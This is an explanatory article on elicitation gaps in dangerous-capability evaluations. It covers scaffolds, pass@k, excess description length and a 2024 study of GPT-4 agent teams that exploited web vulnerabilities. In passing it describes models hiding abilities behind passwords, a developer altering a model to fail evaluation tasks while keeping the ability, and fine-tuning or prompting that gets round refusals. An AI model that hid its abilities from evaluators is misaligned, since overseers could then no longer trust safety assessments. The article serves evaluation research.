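# Elicitation gaps in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

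## What dangerous-capability evaluations measure and what elicitation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as attacking a computer network or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent research groups run others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company manages such risks, counts harm as severe when it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A developer should add stronger safeguards if its model looks able to contribute to harm on that scale, and otherwise has a case for going ahead without them.

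The result of a dangerous-capability evaluation depends a good deal on elicitation, the evaluators' work to bring out a model's best performance. A model that fails with a one-line instruction may succeed with better instructions, better tools or more time. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test measured and the performance that further elicitation could reach.

Suppose evaluators build a practice network of ten computers and ask a model to break in from outside and copy a marked file. Working alone, the model breaks into the first computer, then repeats the same useless command until it reaches its text limit. The evaluators next run three copies of the same model as a team, with one dividing up the work, one searching for weak points and one writing the attack code. This team copies the file. One could argue that the model was able to attack the network all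 along, since nobody retrained it between the two runs, or that the evaluators built a new system and the ability belongs to that system.

### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages in making one. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, which give it a broad base of information. In post-training, they refine it for particular uses. Fine-tuning is a part of post-training in which the model is trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. Evaluators with enough access can also fine-tune a model, for instance to stop it refusing tasks that look harmful.

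The text a model receives is its prompt. To turn the model into an agent, a system that pursues a task by acting and looking at the results, programmers wrap it in a program called a scaffold, or harness. A basic scaffold runs in a loop:

1. The scaffold puts the task, a list of tools and a record of the run so far into a prompt.
2. The model replies with some reasoning and an action, say a command to scan the network.
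3. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the record and starts again, until the model submits an answer or the run hits a limit.

Tools are programs that the scaffold runs at the model's request, such as a command line or a web browser. Most scaffolds do more than this loop requires. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) studies how the parts of a scaffold interfere with one another, using five standard components: an instruction to split tasks into sub-goals, a tool interface, a working memory that persists between steps, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt after each step that asks the model to assess its own work.

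The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at one time. A long task soon produces more than that, so the scaffold has to shorten or drop some of it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) attributes the quality of each response mainly to what the model can see in this window. The token budget is the total text the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A run can fit inside the context window at every step and still exhaust its token budget, as the lone model did in the example.

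Each member of the team has its own context window, so pages of output from a helper's scan need not crowd out the plan in the planner's window. But the three copies may also have read and written far more text in total than the single copy did. Nobody could tell from these two runs alone whether the division of labour or the extra computing made the difference.

### From a threat model to a threshold

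Evaluators start from the harm and work backwards. Beth Barnes of METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do autonomously, contrasted this approach with ordinary AI testing in the AXRP interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). Barnes said that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas METR's evaluations are closer to a protocol, with rules for preparing the model, running the test and checking that the result is meaningful.

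*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps Google DeepMind uses. They begin with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, with what skill, money and access, and by what route. For the practice network, the threat model might describe a small criminal gang that wants to hold a hospital's records to ransom. The evaluators then derive a capability threshold from the threat model, the level at which access to the AI model would significantly increase the gang's ability to do harm compared with the tools it already has.

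Nobody can test this directly without attacking a hospital, so evaluators use a proxy task, such as the practice network, and hope that performance on it correlates with the real ability. Shah and colleagues give another example from biology. Since evaluators cannot let an amateur try to build a weapon, they can check whether a model helps that person pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Some proxies are question-and-answer tests and others are tasks for agents. In human uplift trials, people attempt something difficult with a model's help, and evaluators measure how much it helped.

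Evaluators next carry out elicitation and then score the model. METR's 2024 example protocol shows one way to do this. The evaluators improve their prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning on a development set of tasks, then take the score from a separate test set, because a setup can become too closely fitted to the tasks used to develop it. METR groups the tasks by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long, up to level 6, at 64 to 256 hours. The evaluators average the success rates within each level, add the averages to get L, and convert L into a "horizon" in hours, H = 4^L / 60. A model that always succeeds at level 0, succeeds 94, 80, 50 and 10 per cent of the time at levels 1 to 4, and never succeeds above that has an L of about 3.3 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

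A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass at k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen and colleagues gave the standard way to estimate it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The model makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and c of them succeed. The estimate for that task is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. Evaluators then average the estimates over all tasks. The attempts have to be independent of one another, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

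Suppose the team of three succeeds in 2 attempts out of 20. Its pass at 1 is 10 per cent, its pass at 5 about 45 per cent and its pass at 10 about 76 per cent. The lone model, with no successes in 20, scores zero on all of them. Which figure matters depends on the threat model. A pass at 1 of 10 per cent should worry the hospital more if the gang can try again every night unnoticed than if the defenders lock it out after a single try.

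The last step is to compare the score with the threshold. Under METR's protocol, the developer first adjusts the score to allow for later elicitation or further training. The safety margin is the gap that should remain between the measured score and the threshold to cover elicitation not yet done. Some developers express this margin as an amount of extra training computation or a number of months. In 2024, METR offered a cautious rule of thumb that a model with a measured horizon below one hour seemed unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe.

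The published result of an evaluation can be very short. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treats all three models in that family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that none reaches the High threshold in AI self-improvement. Such conclusions rest on many assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists comprehensive threat modelling, valid proxy tasks and adequate elicitation among the core ones. It finds that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, and proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend them.

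### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, gives a list of techniques in UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a post that introduces its checklist of good practice:

- prompts that encourage the model to think strategically or to break a task into parts;
- access to external tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet;
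- generating several candidate answers and choosing the best;
- an agent scaffold, which guides the model through repeated rounds of refinement or decision-making;
- multi-agent setups, in which several copies of the model criticise one another or debate in order to reach a better conclusion.

The planner and its helpers fit the last item imperfectly, because the Institute describes copies that argue over an answer, whereas a specialised agent team divides the work and gives each copy its own role, prompt and tools. METR and Shah and colleagues also count fine-tuning as elicitation, though it is not among the Institute's examples. Elicitation can have large effects. The Institute cites research in which it improved performance as much as using five to twenty times as much training computation would have.

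According to the Institute, these experiments aim to "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities, which it has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Unlocking an ability reveals something already there, while enhancing it adds to it. The Institute's definition covers both and gives no way to tell which has happened. The newest official guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), uses the same pairing. It was published by NAAIMES, a network of government AI bodies that includes Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. Under either definition, the evaluators in the example were doing elicitation when they added the planner, even if the planner created the ability rather than revealing it.

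This hardly matters for some purposes. If the gang could set up the same planner and helpers, the hospital is in the same danger either way. It matters more when someone says that the model itself can attack networks, or uses the team's success to predict how the model will do in a different scaffold.

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) gives three reasons for evaluators to do more than test a model as it comes. First, people who steal a model, or download one whose weights are public, can fine-tune it and build whatever they like around it. Second, even without the weights, many users trying many approaches may find prompts and tools that the evaluators didn't think of. Third, a developer could in principle alter a model so that it fails the particular tasks in an evaluation but keeps the underlying ability. This is harder to get away with when the evaluators actively try to make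 the model succeed.

Shah and colleagues set the standard for elicitation at about what a motivated bad actor would carry out, but add that there is always another way to improve a score and that the right amount of effort remains an open question. UK AISI notes that bad actors vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to the computing that multi-agent setups need. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends on how much further effort is assumed, and it may be much smaller for a lone amateur than for a state intelligence service.

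No one can observe the whole gap, either. In the example, pass at 1 was zero for the lone model and 10 per cent for the team, so the first test left a gap of at least 10 percentage points. The gap may be larger, because a third helper or a better prompt for the planner might raise the score again. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, sensibly concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how the researchers elicited them is a claim about one test configuration.

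### What a score is for

NAAIMES advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose anything else. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators need to distinguish three purposes: describing a model, comparing models, and showing that a capability is absent.

The easiest claim to support is a description of the result, such as "With this planner, these two helpers and this token budget, the model copied the file in 2 attempts out of 20." This is true even if the model could have succeeded more often with a better scaffold. Its usefulness depends on how closely the setup resembles the one people will use.

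Comparing models needs more care. If evaluators gave one model a team to work with and made another work alone, the difference in scores might come entirely from the scaffold. NAAIMES recommends grading every model's output in the same way, but is more flexible about prompts and settings. Keeping these constant suits some questions, but a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable prompt. A comparison can still be valid when the elicitation gap is large, as long as the gap is about the same for each model.

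The purpose of a dangerous-capability evaluation is often to show that a model lacks a capability. Shah and colleagues write that developers would typically use the results to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary capability. That argument requires evidence that the capability does not exceed a certain level (an upper bound), whereas a successful test run shows that it reaches at least a certain level (a lower bound).

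The danger depends on the model's highest true success rate across all the setups that the people in the threat model could manage. Testing one of these setups estimates its true success rate, which can't exceed that maximum. A success therefore proves that some setup works, provided the success is genuine and the model didn't, for example, find the answer in a file left in the test environment. Because a failure proves only that one setup failed on that attempt, evaluators who want to establish an upper bound need some reason to believe that the setups they didn't try would fail too.

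If the evaluators in the example had stopped after the model failed on its own and reported that it could not attack the network, they would have been wrong. They know from running the team that the model can do it with a planner and two helpers. They still do not know whether five helpers would be enough to attack a network of a hundred computers.

OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities and promises to allow for the uncertainty. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch agreed that evaluations give a lower bound but objected that their whole purpose is to get an upper one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot provide upper bounds at all. *The Singapore Consensus on Global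 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes the milder view that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

The distinction already affects what companies announce. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This is a weaker statement than saying Astra had them. It means that OpenAI's internal evaluations and expert assessments no longer supported the claim that Astra lacked them.

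## Revealing an ability the model has versus supplying one it lacks

To say that a model lacks a capability, evaluators need some idea of what having it would involve. A model can have an ability that it doesn't show when asked, just as we say a pianist can play the piano even when she is on a train without one. The simplest definition, that a model can do only what it does when asked, would rule out latent abilities. It would also imply that the lone model in the practice network gained and lost abilities each time the evaluators reworded its instructions.

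Philosophers have argued about such cases for over a century, and Harding and Sharadin apply this work to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They rely on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what someone is able to do, and performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may still misjudge one in bad light. In these terms, elicitation is an attempt to bring a model's performance up to its competence.

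### When a model counts as able

Harding and Sharadin start from a definition they think most machine-learning researchers implicitly hold: a model is able to do a task if it does the task reliably under at least one set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the method for picking words from the model's predictions and the rest of the software around the model.

The definition requires reliability because even a program that picked words at random would eventually produce a correct attack on any network. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines reliability numerically, for a given computing budget. A task is out of a model's reach if the chance of success is practically zero, and within its capability if the chance exceeds a chosen threshold. Tasks in between are uncertain. Twenty attempts may be too few to tell these cases apart. A model with a true success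 rate of 10 per cent fails twenty times in a row about 12 per cent of the time, so the lone model's zero out of 20 is only weak evidence that it was less able than the team.

Reliable success doesn't prove that a model has the ability being tested. Suppose a user tells a model to answer every question with "57" and then asks for 23 plus 34. The model will give the correct answer every time without doing the addition. Memorisation can cause the same problem across a whole benchmark, because a model may have seen the answers during training.

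Harding and Sharadin's solution is to look only at attempts. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. An output counts as an attempt if the best explanation of it is that the model was aiming at the task, which does not imply that the model has a will. Evaluators can check for this by altering the question. A model that is adding should change its answer when the user changes 23 to 24, and keep the same answer when the user writes "plus" instead of the symbol. The model that always outputs 57 fails the first check. Evaluators discard the outputs that fail such checks and score the rest.

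Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that this test cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs. It is also hard to apply to tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters and evaluators have little that is irrelevant to vary. In such cases, evaluators may have to examine the computations inside the model.

### Refusals, bad prompts, missing facts and worked solutions

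The account handles refusals well. A model that replies that it doesn't help people break into computers hasn't attempted the task, so evaluators should leave that reply out of the score. Harding and Sharadin similarly argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that uses people's preferences between answers to shape a model's behaviour, mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things rather than how often it succeeds when it tries. Further fine-tuning easily undoes this change, and suitable prompts get around it.

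A model that always refuses is harder to evaluate because evaluators have no attempts to score. They could fine-tune it to stop refusing, but Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a different model. They treat success after very little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original had the ability. They also consider an imaginary model that would not try to produce hate speech under any prompt. Most people would say this model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One possible fix is to count a model as able only if some action it is reasonably likely to take would lead to success.

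A badly formatted prompt is the easiest case to classify. If the scaffold runs only commands written between certain marks and the instructions don't mention this, the model may write the right commands as ordinary text, and they won't run. Correcting the instructions adds no knowledge about attacking networks, so it is hard to see how the correction could supply the ability to attack them.

Suppose the first computer runs a program that was released after the model's training data ended and has a default password printed in its manual. The model cannot know the password, but it gets in when the manual is in its prompt. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the manual is one more background condition, so the model counts as able to break in. It seems more accurate to say that the model lacked a fact but had the skill to use it. If the manual is on the internet, the model's not knowing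 the password does very little to protect the hospital.

In the most extreme case, the evaluators could paste the complete list of commands into the prompt. Harding and Sharadin's test doesn't credit the model with the ability if it merely copies them, because it will send the old commands and fail when the evaluators move the marked file to another computer. But if the prompt gives the whole method and leaves blanks for the addresses, the model can fill them in correctly, adjust when the file moves, and pass, even though the evaluators did the difficult thinking. The test can distinguish copying from adapting, but it doesn't measure how much the prompt contributed. A team's role prompts can be anything from "divide the task into steps" to a detailed method of attack.

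One could draw the line at training instead. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its weights. They derived such a pattern by comparing a 14-billion-parameter model's activity with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, then added it to a model half the size. The smaller model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 8.0 to 20.1 per cent. The gains were greater where the capability was already stronger, which supports the view that steering amplified an existing ability.

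This definition is too broad for evaluators. A full explanation in the prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, so anything a model could do with one would count as latent. Even steering may supply something the model lacks. In another experiment, Balasubramanian and colleagues derived the pattern by comparing a small model before and after its post-training, so the pattern may have carried over part of what that training taught the small model.

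### Counting the information that training adds

One could ask how much information the help contained, instead of whether it changed the weights. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) do this for fine-tuning in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Their reason is that two models may both score zero on a test, but if one has a latent ability, someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to bring it out.

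Suppose evaluators fine-tune a model to predict which of two attacks will work on a given computer. Each training example has an input, the description of the computer, and a label, the attack that works. The loss on a label is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 93 per cent gives a loss of about 0.1 bit. The excess description length, or EDL, is then

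EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

- n is the number of training examples.
- ℓᵢ is the loss on label number i when the model first meets it. By then the model has learned from all the earlier labels, but not yet from this one.
- L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. Training may include more passes over the same data, which can lower L_test but add nothing to the sum in brackets.

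Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with an example. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical one. Both have the original model and know the exact training procedure, but Bob has only the training inputs, not their labels. Alice could send the model's billions of weights, but it takes far fewer bits to send the labels, encoded using the model's predictions so that an expected label takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each label, both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. The sum in brackets is the total number of bits Alice sends. Bob's finished model would still need L_test bits for each new label, so the difference is what the model learned from the training data and can use on new cases.

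Take two training runs with ten labels each. Both start with a loss of 1 bit and finish with a test loss of 0.1 bit.

| | Sudden fall | Even fall |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each label before learning from it | 1, 0.2, then 0.1 eight times | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1 |
| Sum of the losses | 2.0 bits | 5.5 bits |
| Ten times the final test loss | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit |
| Excess description length | 1.0 bit | 4.5 bits |

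Testing the model before and after training would show the same improvement in both runs, 0.9 bit per label. In the sudden run, a single label produced nearly all of the improvement, which suggests elicitation. The model probably already had the relevant knowledge and only needed to learn that the task called for it. In the even run, nearly every label contributed to the improvement, which suggests teaching.

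Donoway and colleagues prove that the average improvement equals the drop from the starting loss to the average loss during training, plus EDL divided by n. The two runs differ here in the same way, with 0.8 + 0.1 for the sudden run and 0.45 + 0.45 for the even run.

No particular number of bits marks the border between elicitation and teaching. The value depends on the training procedure, and a low learning rate, which changes the weights only slightly after each example, could produce an even fall in a model that already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks. With only ten labels, chance also strongly affects the result. A low value can mean that the model needed little information or that it learned nothing useful, so evaluators have to read it alongside the improvement in performance.

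### Toy models and experiments

Five simplified cases help explain how the measure behaves. In the simplest, the labels are coin tosses. Each label takes 1 bit to encode before training, and each new label still takes 1 bit afterwards, because memorising past tosses doesn't help the model predict the next one. The expected EDL is therefore zero however long the training lasts.

Another toy model shows how one example can be enough. Someone who asks "What is 2 + 2?" might want "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2". A model that could give any of these answers needs only one example to learn which kind is wanted. More generally, suppose a learner is choosing between eight equally likely rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. If the label is "yes", it provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information and identifies the rule. A yes-or-no label provides at most 1 bit on average,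 but an unlikely label can provide more.

The third toy model shows how average loss can hide a dangerous capability. If a rule saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs, learning it lowers the average loss by only π × Δ. Learning a rare attack that matters for 2 per cent of the test inputs, and saves 1 bit on each, would lower the average loss by 0.02 bit, even though it might be the only attack that threatens the hospital.

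The fourth produces the pattern characteristic of teaching. A task requires K separate pieces of knowledge, and each training example supplies one of them at random. The expected EDL is KΔ[1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)], where u is n/K and Δ is now the saving on each piece once the model knows it. EDL per example rises at first, because a model that knows more of the pieces can use them on more of the test. It peaks at about 1.8K examples, then falls as more of the examples repeat pieces the model has already met. With 100 pieces, the peak comes at around 179 examples, when the model has met about 83 of them. In elicitation, the model already has the pieces, and EDL per example falls from the start. Evaluators would have to repeat the training with data sets of different sizes to see which pattern holds.

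The last toy model illustrates the effect of answer format. If every answer has to begin with "The answer is", a model learns this from a few examples whether or not it can answer the questions. Its loss drops quickly as a result, so the start of a training run that teaches a new ability can look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself.

Testing this on real models is hard because researchers usually don't know in advance whether an ability is latent, unless they have hidden it themselves. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) did this by training models to reveal certain abilities only after a password. Donoway and colleagues' companion experiments instead taught a model a related skill before measuring the target task. Teaching multiplication beforehand turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the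 information it required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is the most convincing of their results, because the researchers changed what the model knew and the measure changed as predicted.

The experiments covered several open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. As training data increased, EDL per token of training labels fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. It dropped almost to zero when the researchers shuffled the labels. *Bits That Count*, the companion paper, finds that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. Its tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

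The number of weights that training has to change gives similar evidence. Training a small set of weights works about as well as training all of them, as long as the set has room for the new information. Donoway and colleagues put the limit on that room at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching, but say they have no theory to explain the figures. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, an earlier study, found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a more fully trained one. So few weights seem unlikely to have contained the skill itself.

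*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of one model on the same data, using as few as 29 examples of written-out reasoning. The version with 32 billion parameters recovered substantial reasoning performance, while those with 1.5 and 7 billion improved slightly or got worse. This suggests that only the largest had the ability to begin with, although the smaller versions' loss on held-out examples did improve. Because EDL is calculated entirely from losses, it could register learning in a case like this even though the model became no better at solving problems.

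### Help that leaves the weights alone

Donoway and colleagues analyze only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on examples with correct answers, and leave reinforcement learning to future work. Scaffolds fall even further outside their analysis because they change no weights. If one applied the formula to a fixed prompt with no training, the average loss on the labels would equal the final test loss, so the expected EDL would be zero. This would be true whether the prompt contained a reminder to check one's work or a complete worked solution.

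Models learn in context, from material in the prompt, as well as through their weights, though they lose what they learned in context when the run ends. This is an important objection to treating every prompt as elicitation, which would be right if models learned only through their weights. Suppose a model can add but cannot multiply, and it multiplies correctly after the evaluators' prompt explains long multiplication in full, with demonstrations. One could call this a latent ability, but it seems at least as natural to say that the prompt taught the model to multiply. In that case, evaluators who credited the model with knowing how to multiply would be overestimating it. They could make the same mistake with a planner whose instructions explain how to attack a network.

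Models can learn substantial new abilities in context. Google's Gemini 1.5, for example, learned to translate English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching material in its prompt. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) measures this kind of learning directly by feeding a model a growing stretch of Wikipedia in each of six languages and recording how many bits it needs to predict the next byte. The model began at 8 bits, which is no better than guessing among the 256 possible values, and needed between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes. It had learned to predict text in languages such as Korean without any change to its weights.

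One of several replies to the objection is that the prompt specifies which task to perform, much as a single example shows how to respond to "2 + 2". This view treats in-context learning as a kind of statistical inference, and Harding and Sharadin find that it fits their own account of prompts with examples. It is plausible when the task is familiar and the format is odd, but much less plausible for Kalamang.

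Learning from an explanation is also an ability, and a weaker model would fail even with the same explanation. Success after an explanation is therefore evidence of what a model can learn, but it reveals little about what the model already knew. If evaluators counted such success as latent ability, a model would have every skill that somebody could explain to it.

For safety, the most important reply is that the distinction makes no difference to a hospital if the gang attacking it could write the same instructions. Whether the gang could do so depends on the threat model. If the threat model describes an amateur, and a security expert spent a month writing the instructions, the evaluators have supplied some of the skill the amateur lacks.

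### Counting the help in a prompt

It would help to know how much information such a prompt contributes. For worked examples, the EDL formula could be used with a small change. Evaluators would add each label to the context instead of training on it, record the loss on the next one, and then subtract n times the loss with all the examples in place from the total. *Learning to Learn a Language* tracks progress in a similar way. Manuals and role prompts are harder to measure because they do not consist of labelled examples, and an agent's attack on a network may involve hundreds of actions before it succeeds or fails as a whole.

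The closest published attempt to measure the size of hints is *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a test in which models must work out how a sequence continues. A hint's size is the number of bits needed to encode its text using a language model's predictions. One item uses the months spelled backwards. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B did not find the months. A hint that mentioned only the months failed, and the one that worked took 39.5 bits to encode. The test also counts the model's effort by adding log₂ of the number of tokens it used. Here the model used 1,792 tokens, which adds about 10.8 bits, for a total of 50.3.

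A similar method could be useful for elicitation. Evaluators would look for the hint with the fewest bits that turns failure into success, and a low bit count would suggest that the model nearly had the ability already. However, they can never try every hint. Even in this small puzzle, the researchers identified two wordings with slightly fewer bits, 37.2 and 38.0, that would quite possibly have worked. The bit count also reflects how unusual a text is, rather than how useful. A line of random characters has many bits but doesn't help the model, and a long manual has far more bits than the one password the model needed from it. Counting all the bits in a scaffold's prompts would therefore tend to exaggerate how much they supplied.

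Evaluators also have to decide which information counts as outside help before they measure anything. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) distinguishes what a system stores from hints it receives for the task at hand. A chess engine's library of opening moves can be part of the engine, whereas a hint about the current position is outside help. To compare two engines fairly, evaluators have to fix the amount of outside help and track how much computation each engine uses. Sunehag uses "grasp" for the performance a system can reach at each level of work with a fixed amount of outside information. A system with little grasp may still succeed by doing far more work, so whether it "knows how" to do a task always depends on how much work it is allowed.

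When a language model runs in a scaffold, whether an ability was revealed or supplied depends on what counts as the system. A prompt that the scaffold composes during the run is a product of the system's own computation if the system includes the whole scaffold, but it is outside input if the system is only the model.

Neither boundary quite settles the case of the practice network. Under the narrow one, a plan that one copy of the model worked out counts as outside help when it reaches another copy, while under the wide one, an attack method that a programmer wrote into the planner's instructions counts as part of the system's existing knowledge. The evaluators would have to trace the planner's advice back to the model or to the programmer to find out whether the team revealed an ability or supplied one.

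## What a team of specialised agents adds to a single model

A specialised agent team can outscore a single copy of the same model for several reasons, and only some of them involve knowledge that the model lacked. The planner in the practice network might have helped in any of these ways:

- giving each helper a fresh context window, free of old output;
- improving the search, by sending a helper to try something else when one approach failed;
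- adding knowledge, through the helpers' prompts, documents and tools;
- making more attempts, since every helper is another chance to succeed.

Fresh contexts and extra attempts contain no information about how to attack a network, so they bring out what the model can already do. Added knowledge supplies something new. Better search could bring out existing ability, if the model worked out what to try next, or supply something new, if a programmer did.

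Splitting the work can also lose information, because each agent has only what the others pass on. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of AI systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for a network's weak points), describes the trade-off. A single agent loses nothing in handovers, but it has to plan, reason and operate its tools within one context window.

### A team of hacking agents in 2024

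The failures of a single agent led to an early study of hacking teams. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested GPT-4 on 15 known security flaws in real software. When they gave it the published description of each flaw, it exploited 87 per cent of them within five attempts. Without the descriptions, it correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one (7 per cent). The agent typically chose one type of attack and tried variations on it instead of trying another type. Fang and colleagues suggested that a planner and subagents (helpers that an agent can start) might improve the results.

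Several of the same researchers then built such a team. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, gave it three kinds of role:

- A planner explores the website and decides which kinds of flaw to look for, and on which pages.
- A team manager chooses a specialist for each job, reads the results, and can send the same specialist back with more detailed instructions.
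- Six specialists carry out the work. Four of them each handle one class of web flaw, one operates a vulnerability scanner, and one is a general web-hacking agent.

Every specialist had a browser, a command line and tools for handling files, and two had an extra security program. The researchers collected five or six web documents for each specialist. They wrote the prompts from a shared template, which they tailored to include necessary details such as a user account.

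The test used 14 real web vulnerabilities, all made public after GPT-4's stated training cutoff. Zhu and colleagues reproduced them on isolated copies of the software and read the records of the runs to confirm each success. They call the vulnerabilities zero-day, a term for flaws unknown to the people running the software, because nobody told the agents what the flaws were. The table gives the results. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the ratios they report.

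| Setup, all using GPT-4 | Pass at 1 | Pass at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, told the vulnerability | – | about 76% |
| Full team | 18% | 42% |
| Team without documents | about 9% | about 34% |
| Team with one general agent instead of specialists | about 9% | about 21% |
| Single agent, not told the vulnerability | about 4% | about 21% |
| Specialists chosen at random, no planner or manager | about 1% | about 7% |

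The team was therefore 4.3 times as successful as the single agent that was not told about the vulnerability on pass@1, and 2.0 times as successful on pass@5. The agent that was told about the vulnerability still outperformed the team, by a factor of up to 1.8 on pass@5.

With only 14 vulnerabilities, these percentages are very imprecise. The pass at 5 figures correspond to about six vulnerabilities for the team (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 21 to 67 per cent) and three for the single agent (8 to 48 per cent). Both faced the same tasks, which helps the comparison, but if the team solved everything the single agent did, its whole advantage comes from three vulnerabilities. The pass at 1 figures are firmer. If each vulnerability had five runs, they correspond to about 13 successes in 70 for the team and 3 for the single agent, although runs on the same vulnerability aren't independent.

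GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, a model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges in a test on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, up from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues is still useful because it includes ablations, which remove one component at a time to see how much it contributed.

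### What the ablations suggest

Replacing the specialists with one general cybersecurity agent roughly halved both scores. The remaining team still had a planner, a manager and a fresh context for each job. Its pass at 1 score was about twice the single agent's, but its pass at 5 score was no better. This suggests that planning and fresh contexts made success more frequent without enabling the team to exploit many more vulnerabilities. The specialists' contribution could be added knowledge or broader search, because the swap removed both their specialised prompts, documents and tools and the push to try several kinds of attack.

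Removing only the documents cut pass at 1 by a factor of 2.1 but pass at 5 by just 20 per cent, or about one vulnerability. The documents are the clearest case of added knowledge, yet GPT-4 could apparently still exploit most of the same vulnerabilities without them, only less often. Attackers who can keep retrying would lose little without the documents, and could collect similar ones from the web anyway.

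The largest drop came when Zhu and colleagues removed the hierarchy and called specialists at random. Pass at 1 fell by a factor of 13 and pass at 5 by a factor of 6, so the specialists scored lower than the single agent. Their documents and tools evidently helped little without something to direct them, which points to search as the explanation. However, the hierarchy also passed findings from one run to the next and decided how many specialists to call, so part of the drop may come from lost information or fewer attempts.

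These effects can't be combined to explain the team's success, because the parts depend on one another. If each part contributed independently, the three factors at pass@1 would multiply to about 57, but the full team was only 4.3 times as successful as the single agent. This dependence is expected, since a manager without specialists has nothing to choose between.

None of the ablations isolates the effect of the number of attempts. In one run that Zhu and colleagues describe in detail, the manager called three specialists and each worked on the site three times, so what counted as one attempt by the team included nine attempts by specialists. One specialist exploited its target vulnerability only on its third try. Another succeeded on its first, after the manager had given it a narrower job. Zhu and colleagues argue that the manager was using what earlier attempts by specialists had found,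 which independent attempts could not do.

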